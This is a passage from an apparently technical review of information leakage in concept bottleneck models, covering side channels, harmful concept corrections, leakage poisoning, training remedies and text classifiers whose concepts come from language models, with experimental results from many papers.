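The overlap test can't measure that contribution because it uses only the largest weights. If five named concepts each add 2 to the score for a species and 500 unnamed values each add 0.05, the named concepts fill the top-five list but contribute 10 to the score, while the unnamed values contribute 25.

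Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial reasons are still useful. Experts often explain their own decisions only in part, and users can still correct the concepts the model names. He also argues that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts explains no more than a leaky one, since neither can fully account for the label, so he sees no reason to accept a large loss of accuracy to avoid leakage.

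The argument is persuasive if an explanation is meant to show what makes a bird a member of its species, but weaker if it is meant to show why the model made its decision. A non-leaky model with 22 concepts may give the wrong species, but it bases its decision only on those concepts. The leaky model gives a better answer, but its concepts don't fully account for that answer. A complete account matters when someone has to justify a decision to the person it affects, or check that the decision did not depend on something it shouldn't have.

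Havasi and colleagues recommend including the unnamed values in their side-channel model when accuracy has priority and a partial explanation is enough. When an operator needs to know every concept behind a decision, they recommend having the model infer those values from the named concepts instead of the image, which somewhat reduces accuracy. In either case, keeping the extra information in a separate channel helps because users can be told that part of the decision is unexplained, whereas they would have no sign of information hidden in the fur score.

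### Corrections that help only when complete

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that sufficiency and localization can't guarantee that a model responds well to corrections, because that also depends on how the label predictor uses the information. Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author, prove this by constructing cases in which localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet replacing the predicted concepts with true ones increases the expected error by any chosen amount. The increase can be this large because they measure squared error, which has no upper bound, whereas accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points.

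Such harm can arise even when a model meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions exactly. Suppose every cat and no dog has pointed ears, and the encoder gives the wrong ear score for 10% of photographs. An unnamed value marks each error, and the label predictor reverses the ear score whenever the mark is present, so the model's labels are always right. If a user corrects a wrong ear score, the mark stays in place and the label predictor reverses the corrected score. Correcting every wrong score therefore lowers the accuracy from 100% to 90%.

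L_int would penalise this arrangement because it measures the error after all the concepts have been corrected. It doesn't directly constrain what happens when a user corrects only some of them. Verghese and colleagues found that L_int reduced the harm from full correction but didn't reliably prevent harm from partial correction, especially when the concept list was incomplete. Partial correction is the normal case, since nobody is likely to check hundreds of concepts.

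They therefore propose a stricter standard: correcting one more concept should never increase the average error, whichever concepts the user has already corrected. They also add a training loss that penalises such increases. Combining it with L_int substantially reduced how often partial corrections increased the error, and by how much. Testing every possible set of corrections is feasible only when there are few concept groups. The seven groups of bird concepts in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment allow 128 sets, but all 28 groups allow about 268 million. An ordinary correction curve samples only a few of these, so a smooth rise in accuracy doesn't show that every correction is safe.

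### Leakage poisoning

All the tests so far assume that the inputs resemble the training data. Corrections may be most valuable when the inputs don't, for example when an x-ray is too noisy for the model but a radiologist can still read it. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by adding random specks to up to 10% of an image.

An experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, used 143 machine-labelled concepts. With all the concepts corrected, a plain CBM was 89.3% accurate on both clean and noisy images. A concept embedding model was 90.6% accurate on clean images but only 75.3% on noisy ones. Both models received the same concept values, so the difference must come from other information that reached the label predictor.

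The plain CBM has to give the same result in both conditions, because correcting a concept sets it to a fixed number, and once every concept is fixed, nothing from the image reaches the label predictor. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from each image for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction chooses between them, but the chosen vector still contains information about the image. This information helps when the image is normal, but when it isn't, the vector can be unlike any the label predictor was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, and they observed related problems in models with side channels.

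Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for corrections. For any set of corrected concepts and any kind of input, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that knows only the corrected values. When all the concepts are corrected, that predictor's accuracy is also the ceiling in the leakage test, which a non-leaky model can't exceed. A leaky model should still reach at least this accuracy to be useful. If noise made the side channel in the cat-and-dog example indicate "cat" for every animal, the model would be right only 50% of the time, even with perfect concepts. The user would do better to ignore the model and predict from the ears alone, which is right 90% of the time.

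The proposed remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part, shared by all images, and an image-specific part. It multiplies the image-specific part by 1 − H(p̂), where H(p̂) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted concept probability. At a probability of 0.5, the factor is 0 and the model uses only the fixed part. At 0.99, the factor is 0.92 and the model keeps most of the image-specific part. The training loss also rewards correct decisions from the fixed parts alone.

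On the incomplete animal dataset, correcting all the concepts raised MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images from 17% to 84%, compared with 89% to 98% on clean ones. MixCEM usually met or came close to the minimum standard, except on CIFAR-10 and in parts of a test on faces. The researchers attribute these exceptions to unreliable concept labels. The method also depends on the encoder becoming less certain when an image is unusual. The encoder did so on the noisy images tested, but one that was confidently wrong would let the harmful information through. An expert also can't correct a concept if the image is too poor for them to identify it.

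Koh and colleagues had earlier tested a change in background rather than noise. They placed each bird species against its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time, compared with 48% for a joint CBM. They explain that a concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting the concept. This protection can weaken when a model lets information bypass the concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the test with an incomplete list of concepts and corrected every concept on it, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than an embedding model without MixCEM's safeguards.

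In his later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these risks are a legitimate concern but regards reliance on accidental patterns as a general problem of neural networks.

The noise experiment also suggests a check that works even when the concept list is complete. If a researcher fixes all the concept values and changing the image still changes the decision, information is reaching the label predictor by another route. The check doesn't require an estimate of a ceiling or the true concept values, since any fixed values will do. It can't detect a code hidden in the concept scores, because fixing the scores removes it.

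## Training changes that reduce leakage, and their cost

A developer whose model fails these tests can change its training to limit what information the concept values can hold or how the label predictor can use them. If the concept list is incomplete, an effective remedy usually lowers accuracy, because some correct predictions depended on leaked information. Alternatively, the developer can let the missing information affect the prediction in a way that users can see.

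### Predicting yes-or-no concepts in sequence

Havasi and colleagues kept hard concepts, which limit leakage, and tried to recover the accuracy they cost. They traced part of the loss to encoders that predict each concept separately and so can't express that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. Their autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in a fixed order, and each prediction uses the answers to all the earlier ones:

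p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) × p(c₂|x, c₁) × … × p(c_k|x, c₁, …, c_k−1)

The model samples a yes or no for the first concept, feeds that answer into a small network that predicts the second, and continues down the list. It repeats this 200 times and averages the label predictions. If it can't tell fur from scales, about half of the 200 sets of answers include fur and half include scales, but almost none include both.

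The model draws concepts in order, so the concepts drawn before a corrected one don't take the correction into account. To fix this, Havasi and colleagues weight each draw by the probability that the encoder gave to the corrected value. Suppose "fur" comes first and has a probability of 0.5, and the encoder gives "scales" a probability of 0.02 if fur is present and 0.98 if it is absent. If a user sets "scales" to yes, draws with fur get a weight of 0.02 and draws without it get 0.98, so the probability of fur falls from 50% to 2%.

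| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Hospital records: all concepts right | Hospital records: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The autoregressive model predicted the concepts best on both datasets and was within a point of the best soft model on species. It also performed best when concepts were corrected. Some of its advantage on the birds may come from the label predictor, which was a two-layer network in the hard models and a linear one in the soft models. Using a different setup, Kalampalikis and colleagues later found that an autoregressive model identified 67.0% of the species, compared with 73.8% for a plain CBM. Havasi and colleagues also report that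 the autoregressive model took about five times as long to train as a soft one on the birds and about seven times as long on the hospital records.

For incomplete concept lists, they used the side channel described earlier, with 100 unnamed values for the birds and 20 for the hospital records. The channel can be averaged out by drawing these values from a small network that predicts them from the named concepts. Models trained on partial lists matched the accuracy of joint soft models when the side channel was on, and that of models without one when it was averaged out.

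### Averaging repeated yes-or-no answers

Rounding a concept score removes legitimate uncertainty along with any information hidden in the score. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the model is in use, running the encoder repeatedly and averaging the results.

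The method works only if the encoder rounds each prediction before averaging. Fur scores that stay near 0.88 and 0.90 both round to "yes" in every run, so each averages to exactly 1. A borderline score rounds to "yes" in only some runs, so its average falls between 0 and 1. On artificial data with a concept unrelated to the label, averaging the soft scores left accuracy at 84%, but averaging the rounded ones reduced it to 50%, which is chance. On data where uncertainty about the concept was a fair clue to the label, rounding alone gave 52% accuracy, and rounding followed by averaging gave 95%. These tests used very simple data, and the label never influenced the encoder, so they don't show whether the method would work with joint training.

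### Penalties on surplus information

Almudévar and colleagues leave the values soft and add a term to the joint loss that penalises any information beyond the named concept:

total loss = Ly + β Lc + γ Σⱼ KL( p(ĉⱼ|x) ‖ q(ĉⱼ|cⱼ) )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of a concept value given the whole input with a distribution that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder outputs a number and adds random noise to it with a standard deviation of 1. The target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's number and the target.

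This heavily penalizes a reliable fur-and-tail code. An encoder could output 3.1 for fur and 2.9 for tail for a cat, and the reverse for a dog, with almost no penalty. But because of the noise, a label predictor that compared the two values would identify the species correctly only 56% of the time. For 99% accuracy, the values would have to be about 4.6 and 1.4, which would add 2.7 nats to the penalty before weighting by γ. In the ordinary model, the code added only 0.02 nats to the concept loss.

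To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some features off the concept list. They then measured how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares a plain CBM with one trained under the strongest penalty:

| Dataset | Surplus information, plain | Surplus information, penalised | Label accuracy, plain | Label accuracy, penalised |
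|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell by half a point at most. The collapse in label accuracy on the first two datasets is a sign of success, since autoregressive hard models scored about the same (24.2% and 29.7%). The concepts listed for those datasets carry little information about the label, and the plain CBM had been using other information to predict it. The penalty worked less well on photographs. The CIFAR-10 model lost 3.3 points of accuracy but kept nearly all the surplus information, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on varied data.

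Even a large reduction in surplus information may not be enough. On the 3D shapes, a weaker penalty cut it from 18.1% to 2.5%, but label accuracy stayed at 100%. In practice, developers also can't measure information about features that nobody has labelled. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using other scores to help choose γ, including the oracle impurity score (OIS), although Parisini and colleagues had found that OIS varied a lot between runs.

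*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead adds β I(X;Ĉ), which penalises all the information that the concept values carry about the input. For a single concept, this information has two parts:

I(X;Ĉi) = I(Ci;Ĉi) + I(X;Ĉi|Ci)

A concept's value can contain both information about the named concept, which it should have, and surplus information. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the surplus. A penalty on the total also discourages information about the concept, so the concept loss has to preserve it.

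With the penalty, soft joint models nevertheless scored better on every reported measure on the birds. Species accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%, concept accuracy rose from 95.6% to 95.8%, and OIS fell from 4.7 to 2.0. Label accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY, another set of photographs, but changed little and sometimes fell on the animal photographs. Missing concepts remained a problem. After the researchers removed the most predictive half of the bird concepts, OIS was 13.2 with the penalty and 16.3 without it, both far above the 4.7 that the unpenalised model scored with the full list.

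The penalty may not work for the stated reason. It should reduce the information that plain CBMs carry about the input, but the penalised versions carried more than the unpenalised ones. The paper attributes this to ordinary CBMs discarding useful information along with the noise. But the penalised models also have a slightly different, probabilistic design, which could account for some of the improvement. A comparison of six values of β was inconclusive.

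### Restricting which concepts affect which labels

Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the label predictor instead. In their design, CREAM, the developer specifies which concepts may influence which labels, and the model removes every other connection. For example, the concept "Tops" can affect the scores for T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, but not for trousers. The developer can also specify links between concepts, or declare a group of concepts mutually exclusive so that their scores must add up to 1.

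They tested each restriction without a side channel on the incomplete clothing list, where the true concepts allow at most 60% accuracy:

| Mutually exclusive groups | Restricted links | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Surplus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Between concepts | 90.3% | 96.4% | 30.3 |
| No | Concepts to labels | 57.3% | 99.1% | 0 |
| No | Both | 57.4% | 99.0% | 0 |
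| Yes | Between concepts | 67.6% | 98.5% | 7.6 |
| Yes | Concepts to labels | 57.3% | 99.1% | 0 |
| Yes | Both | 57.1% | 99.1% | 0 |

Restricting the links from concepts to labels eliminated the surplus every time. An unrestricted predictor can identify a pullover from small differences among all the scores, including the one for "shoes", while a restricted predictor uses only the score for "tops". That score could still encode the garment, with a different range for each one, though this apparently didn't happen in training. The method also wouldn't stop the fur-and-tail code if both concepts had legitimate links to both species. The evidence comes from a single dataset, the only one in the paper on which a model without a side channel beat the ceiling.

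The restrictions reduce accuracy little, if at all, when the concepts are adequate. With the complete clothing list, CREAM without a side channel reached 92.3% accuracy, against 92.0% for a plain CBM. On the bird dataset, it lost 2.6 points of species accuracy but gained almost 5 points of concept accuracy. It took 2.4 times as long to train as the plain CBM, while the autoregressive model took 14 times as long.

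When the concept list is incomplete, CREAM can add a side channel, which is randomly switched off during training so that the model doesn't rely on it too much. On the clothing images, the channel's output varied for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts can't tell apart, and was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which they can identify. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) controls this reliance more directly by adding a training penalty for the difference between the model's predictions with the channel on and off.

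### Allowing leakage in a controlled form

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* first fits a decision tree to hard concepts. If a branch ends with mixed labels, the method may split it again using soft concept values, and it measures leakage as the resulting drop in uncertainty. For example, a branch with 90% cats and 10% dogs has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so a soft split that separated them perfectly would count as 0.47 bits of leakage. Users can see which decisions depended on a soft split.

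Verghese and colleagues allow a side channel and use the penalty on harmful corrections described earlier. They calculate it on randomly sampled sets of corrected concepts. The penalty can change only the side channel and the label predictor, so the model can't reduce it by distorting the concept predictions. They tested it on classifying bird species with incomplete lists of 50 concepts. When they trained with only Espinosa Zarlenga's loss for full correction, 91.2% of the sampled correction sequences included a point where the model did worse than with no corrections. Adding the penalty reduced this to 51.4%, while species accuracy fell from 78.2% to 78.1%.

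### Nonsense concepts and the linearity problem

Many newer CBMs get their concept scores from models such as CLIP. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a purely linear design makes these concepts almost irrelevant. If the encoder multiplies an image representation h(x) by a matrix W_c, and the label predictor multiplies the result by W_f, then

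W_f W_c h(x) = W h(x)

The two steps amount to one linear classifier. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, such models were more than 85% accurate even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or vocabulary from Roman law.

Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step inside the encoder. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. But the model was still right more than half the time with the random strings, on a task where guessing is right 1% of the time, so their conclusion that predictions must now pass through the concepts goes too far.

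They also propose checking a concept list before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept scores to probabilities and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet subset, the entropy averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings, equivalent to an even spread over 39 and 97 concepts. The difference was much smaller on the bird dataset (4.31 against 4.55). The check can help reject an irrelevant list, but it doesn't show that a list is complete or that a trained model won't leak.

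To recover accuracy, Tapli and colleagues train the label predictor to imitate an ordinary classifier. This raised accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary classifier. The concept values stay the same, so the label predictor must be using them more effectively, possibly by drawing on information that the concept names don't describe. The researchers say these models still need testing for leakage.

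### Which remedies suit which models

The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works, because none of these papers tested a language model that developers could access only through prompts.

| Remedy | Needs true concept labels | Handles incomplete concepts | Usable when the encoder is reached only by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive hard concepts | Yes | With a side channel | Roughly, by including earlier answers in the prompt |
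| Averaged yes-or-no answers | Yes, to train the encoder | No, accuracy falls | Roughly, by repeating each question |
| Information penalties | Yes | No, accuracy falls or leakage remains | No |
| Restricted concept-to-label links | Yes, to train the encoder | With a side channel | Yes |
| Soft splits in a tree | Yes | Yes, with visible leakage | Yes, if the model gives scores |
| Penalty on harmful corrections | Yes | With a side channel | Yes, with a labelled sample |
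| Non-linear encoder | No | Not shown | No |

Developers who can only prompt a language model can control the form of its answers and the design of the label predictor, but they can't add a loss term to the language model or switch off its neurons. Asking for a yes or no removes the decimals, though systematic errors in the answers can still leak information. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that adding a sentence saying a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted a language model's annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. A label predictor fitted to such answers could learn to use the backer's fame. Fitting it to a sample of human-labelled concepts would prevent this, although the language model's wrong answers would still affect its decisions.

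## Text classifiers built on concepts extracted by language models

Most of the experiments so far used images with human-labelled concepts. Text classifiers usually have no such labels, so a language model proposes the concepts, a model scores each text on them, and a simple label predictor classifies the text from those scores. Suppose the task is to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and one negative review reads, "Superb lobster, but forty dollars for a starter is outrageous."

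### One review, two designs

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Text Bottleneck Models (TBMs), in which a large language model both finds the concepts and assigns each one a categorical value. For the lobster review, the language model might record food quality as good, price as bad and service as not mentioned.

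A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the concept values. Suppose good counts as 1, bad as −1 and not mentioned as 0, and the weights are 1 for food, 1.5 for price and 1.2 for service. The review's total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability that the review is negative. A user who thinks price shouldn't count can change its value to "not mentioned". The total then rises to 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the review is positive.

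The concept list grows in rounds. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), a later paper on structuring clinical notes, each round trains the classifier, finds the examples with the highest loss and uses them to extract more concepts. If the classifier keeps misjudging reviews that complain about noise, the language model might add "noise level". Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, but *ClinStructor* reports that these had about 250 examples each. The method also needs several language-model queries for every text.

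Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, designed CB-LLM, a method that needs fewer language model queries. One of their datasets has 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, so asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would take 267 million queries. CB-LLM uses ChatGPT only to list concepts for each class. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, then scores how similar each text is to each concept name. The scoring took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets, whereas Llama 3 8B needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

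The next step, which Sun and colleagues call automatic concept correction, uses the true label y. For a concept i with similarity score s_i, the training target is

target_i = s_i if s_i > 0 and concept i is on the list for class y; otherwise 0

They train a language model such as RoBERTa to reproduce these targets from the text, and then fit a linear label predictor with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. With some illustrative similarity scores, the correction step treats the lobster review like this:

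| Concept | On the list for | Similarity score | Target if labelled negative | Target if labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavors | Positive | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Generous portion sizes | Positive | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Slow service | Negative | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The review praises the food, but because its label is negative, the encoder learns that "amazing flavors" is absent. If the same review had a positive label, the encoder would learn that the starter was not overpriced. The targets contain the whole label, since the class can always be identified from which targets are above zero.

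### Accuracy and human ratings

Sun and colleagues tested CB-LLM on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news topics (AG News) and encyclopaedia categories (DBpedia). For comparison, they built a classifier in the style of TBMs, with Llama 3 8B labelling 1,000 texts per dataset. The table gives label accuracy:

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
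| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| TBM-style classifier | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

With correction, CB-LLM matches an ordinary network to within a percentage point and slightly beats it on two datasets. Without correction, it does worse than the TBM-style classifier on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues describe it as significantly better. CB-LLM's advantage therefore comes from the correction step, which uses the label.

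They attribute the gain of about 3.6 points to more accurate concept scores. This may explain part of the gain, since most positive reviews don't complain about prices and should therefore score zero for "overpriced". But the encoder can reproduce the targets only by working out the class of the review, and a concept layer that encodes the class will predict it well whatever the concepts are. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but the random-word test of De Santis and colleagues could if researchers kept each concept's class and replaced its name with an unrelated word. The original VLG-CBM, which also tied concepts to classes in advance, failed that test.

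Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers a concept with the texts that activated it most, and asked them to rate how well they matched on a scale from 1 to 5. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the TBM-style classifier averaged 2.75, though the two tied at 3.47 on the film reviews. Workers also preferred CB-LLM's explanations more often. The TBM-style classifier may have scored low partly because it used a small labelling model, whereas the original TBMs used GPT-4.

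These ratings cover only the texts that score highest on each concept. For "overpriced", these are likely to be negative reviews about high prices, and workers will rightly approve of them. Workers would not see a positive review that mentions high prices but has a low score because correction trained it towards zero, or an angry review about something else that gets a middling score.

Sun and colleagues intervened on the Yelp classifier by switching off the concept "overpriced", and 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of them (79%) clearly said that something was overpriced. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the concept had caused most of the negative classifications. It's decent evidence, but they give no baseline for comparison, such as the share of all negative reviews that complain about prices. The other 564 reviews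 also depended on "overpriced" for their negative classification, but the separate model found no clear complaint about prices in them. The separate model probably missed complaints in some of these, but an "overpriced" score that also responds to general dissatisfaction would produce the same result.

They also built a version of CB-LLM that generates text. Named concepts can't determine every next word, so this version has a side channel of unnamed values. To keep concept information out of the side channel, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from it, and trained the channel to make that classifier fail. They set one concept to a high value and checked whether the generated text matched it. On DBpedia, with 14 categories, it matched 76% of the time, compared with 21% without this adversarial training. On AG News, the figures were 85% and 52%. Without the adversarial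 training, the side channel could largely override the named concepts. Even with it, the channel might hold concept information in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

### How extra information enters the concept values

A language model may propose a concept that restates the label. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), the concept "Food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown, which is close to a verdict on the restaurant, and "overall impression" would be closer still. By the definitions used earlier, this need not be leakage, because the true value of "overall impression" contains the same information about the label. The explanation is then accurate but adds almost nothing to the label. Leakage occurs when the value assigned to a narrower concept, such as "overpriced", contains information about the label that the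 concept's true value does not. The correction step in CB-LLM shows this in the training targets, though the size of the effect on the finished model is unknown.

Developers can look for concepts that restate the label by training a label predictor on each concept alone. If one concept predicts the label almost as well as the full list does, they should ask whether anyone would accept it as a reason for the label. If the concept is narrow, they also need people to judge its value without seeing the label, to tell whether it really is that informative.

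A language model that reads a whole review can infer the overall sentiment and assign concept values to match, even if it was never trained on the labels. Suppose 500 negative and 500 positive reviews never mention the service. The correct value for service is "not mentioned" in every review, so it provides no information about the label. If the language model instead records poor service for 60% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones, the recorded values provide 0.21 bits of information about the label. Rounding can't remove this information because the values are already categories.

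For TBMs, this route is an inference from how the method works. The closest demonstration is the annotation experiment mentioned earlier, in which a sentence about a famous backer shifted a language model's scores for a business model. Editing the text would check for it directly. Deleting every remark about the service should change the service value to "not mentioned", and turning a complaint about the food into praise should not change the service value. It also makes sense to ask about each concept in a separate query that doesn't reveal the task, although a capable model may guess it.

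Graded concept scores can carry more extra information than binary ones. A similarity score compares the meaning of the whole text with the concept name, so an angry review may score higher on "slow service" than a friendly one even when neither mentions the staff. Moreau and colleagues measured substantial task leakage in news classifiers trained on machine-made scores (results below). Rounding the scores is the natural check, but it has the problems described in the section on interventions.

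Free text can carry even more hidden information than concept values. In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida have a model write an explanation of an image and then predict the label from the explanation. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains a text classifier on image captions. Each choice between two equally natural words can carry as much hidden information as a hard concept value, without making the caption less accurate.

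*Caption Bottleneck Models* argues that the design resists leakage because the classifier can't influence the captions and never receives the pixels. Training therefore doesn't push the captioner to encode extra information for the classifier. But the classifier learns from the captioner's output, so the training is sequential in the terms used here, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage can occur without any influence from the label. If the captioner uses "perched" more often for some species than others, the classifier can use that difference to predict the species. Leakage through word choice remains an inference, which researchers could test by having another model paraphrase each caption, keeping its content but changing the wording, and checking whether accuracy falls.

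The choice of concepts is a less obvious source. TBMs add concepts that help with misclassified examples, so the final list consists of concepts whose machine-assigned values fit the labels. With 250 examples and two equally common classes, a yes-or-no concept unrelated to the label will match it about 50% of the time, but the best of 100 such concepts will match it about 58% by chance. Testing on new texts exposes this kind of overfitting.

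Selection can also favour the concepts that leak most, and testing on new texts won't reveal this. Suppose "service" and "portion size" would be equally informative if scored correctly, but the language model tends to fill in "service" from the overall tone of the review. The machine values for "service" will then fit the labels better, on new texts as well as old ones, so the method will select "service" over "portion size". This too is an inference, and developers could test it by comparing hand-labelled values for the concepts that the method kept and the ones it rejected.

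### Why text studies seldom measure leakage

Several of these checks and most of the leakage scores described earlier need true concept values, which are much rarer for text than for images. The main evaluation of CB-LLM covers accuracy, cost and human ratings but doesn't include a leakage score. With a modest sample of 400 hand-labelled texts, a developer could estimate the error rate of a yes-or-no concept to within about five percentage points.

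For now, the most careful comparison of machine and expert labels uses images. Debole and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) gave every model the same expert-written concept list, so differences in results came from the labels and the training. Label quality ranged from excellent on birds to very poor on simple shapes. On photographs of celebrities, the best labeller was LLaVA, a multimodal language model, with 69% precision and 67% recall.

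Their leakage score, LEAK, summarises the test described earlier, in which they add concepts one at a time, least relevant first, and compare classifiers trained on predicted and true values. If gap_l is the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) from the first l predicted values minus the F1 score from the first l true values, then

LEAK = sum of max(gap_l, 0) / sum of (1 − F1 of the true-value classifier with l concepts)

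The numerator is the total surplus from the predicted values, and the denominator is the largest total surplus possible. Suppose the true values of three concepts give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, while the predicted values give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85. The surpluses are 0.20, 0.15 and 0, which sum to 0.35. The largest possible surpluses are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, which sum to 1, so LEAK is 0.35.

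In a test with artificial data, random concept values scored 0.02. Values that encoded the label scored between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on how much noise Debole and colleagues added. The results for trained models, with the F1 score for the label in brackets, were:

| Model (source of concept labels) | Shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM (people or known values) | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
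| Simple baseline (LLaVA) | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| LF-CBM (CLIP) | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |

Models trained on more accurate concept labels did not reliably leak less. On the celebrity photographs, LLaVA labelled the concepts most accurately, but the model trained on its labels had a LEAK of 0.99. The two models that used CLIP's less accurate scores leaked about as much as the standard CBM, or slightly more. The standard CBM leaked on all three datasets.

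Low LEAK scores are hard to interpret because, as Debole and colleagues warn, an inaccurate model will tend to have one. On the shapes, the two models with the least leakage were also the worst at predicting the label. The bird concepts leave little room for a surplus, because the majority labels identify the species. The score also depends directly on how well the predicted concepts predict the label, which probably explains some of its correlation with label F1 (0.64 over 75 trained models and 0.97 for the birds alone).

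According to the study's abstract, concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but the detailed results are more mixed. Models with more accurate concepts also separated them better from one another (a correlation of 0.86) and had lower oracle impurity scores (−0.76). LEAK did not correlate with either of these. Concept accuracy can therefore give a developer some idea of whether "beard" has been mixed up with "bald", but little idea of whether either concept's value carries extra information about the label.

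### Training a classifier against leakage

The 2026 study by Moreau and colleagues is unusual in measuring leakage in text classifiers and training a model to reduce it. Their model, f-CBM, takes text with or without an image and addresses concept errors and leakage together. In a preliminary experiment on news articles, the concepts with the largest errors also had the most task leakage, and concepts with more task leakage also had more interconcept leakage.

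They add a loss based on CTL, the concepts-task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues:

L_leak = ( [I(Ĉi;Y) − I(Ci;Y)] / H(Y) )²

CTL counts only excess information about the label, but the squared term also penalises a concept value that carries too little. The information is estimated with smooth curves fitted to the concept values, so that a small change in a value produces a small change in the loss, which makes the loss usable for training.

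They also replace the linear label predictor with a single layer of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. A linear predictor multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight, whereas this layer learns a curve for each pair of concept and class, then adds up the results. For example, a higher score for "championships" can count in favour of the class "Sports" up to a point, then have no further effect. This flexibility is meant to reduce the leakage that overly simple predictors can cause. Users can still plot each curve to see what a concept contributes.

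On AG News, the version with the smaller of two encoders gave these results:

| Model | Label accuracy | Concept error | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| Label-free CBM | 91.0% | 1.264 | 0.212 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.101 | 0.244 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary network | 90.6% | – | – |

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) introduced CT-CBM, which uses a small language model to label concepts and repeatedly adds important, easily identified ones. The four news topics are equally common, so the label has two bits of entropy, and a CTL of 0.244 means that, on average, a concept's value carries about half a bit more information about the topic than its reference value does. For f-CBM, the difference is about 0.01 bits. The label-free model's large concept error is harder to interpret, because its training loss measures whether the scores have the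 right pattern, regardless of their scale.

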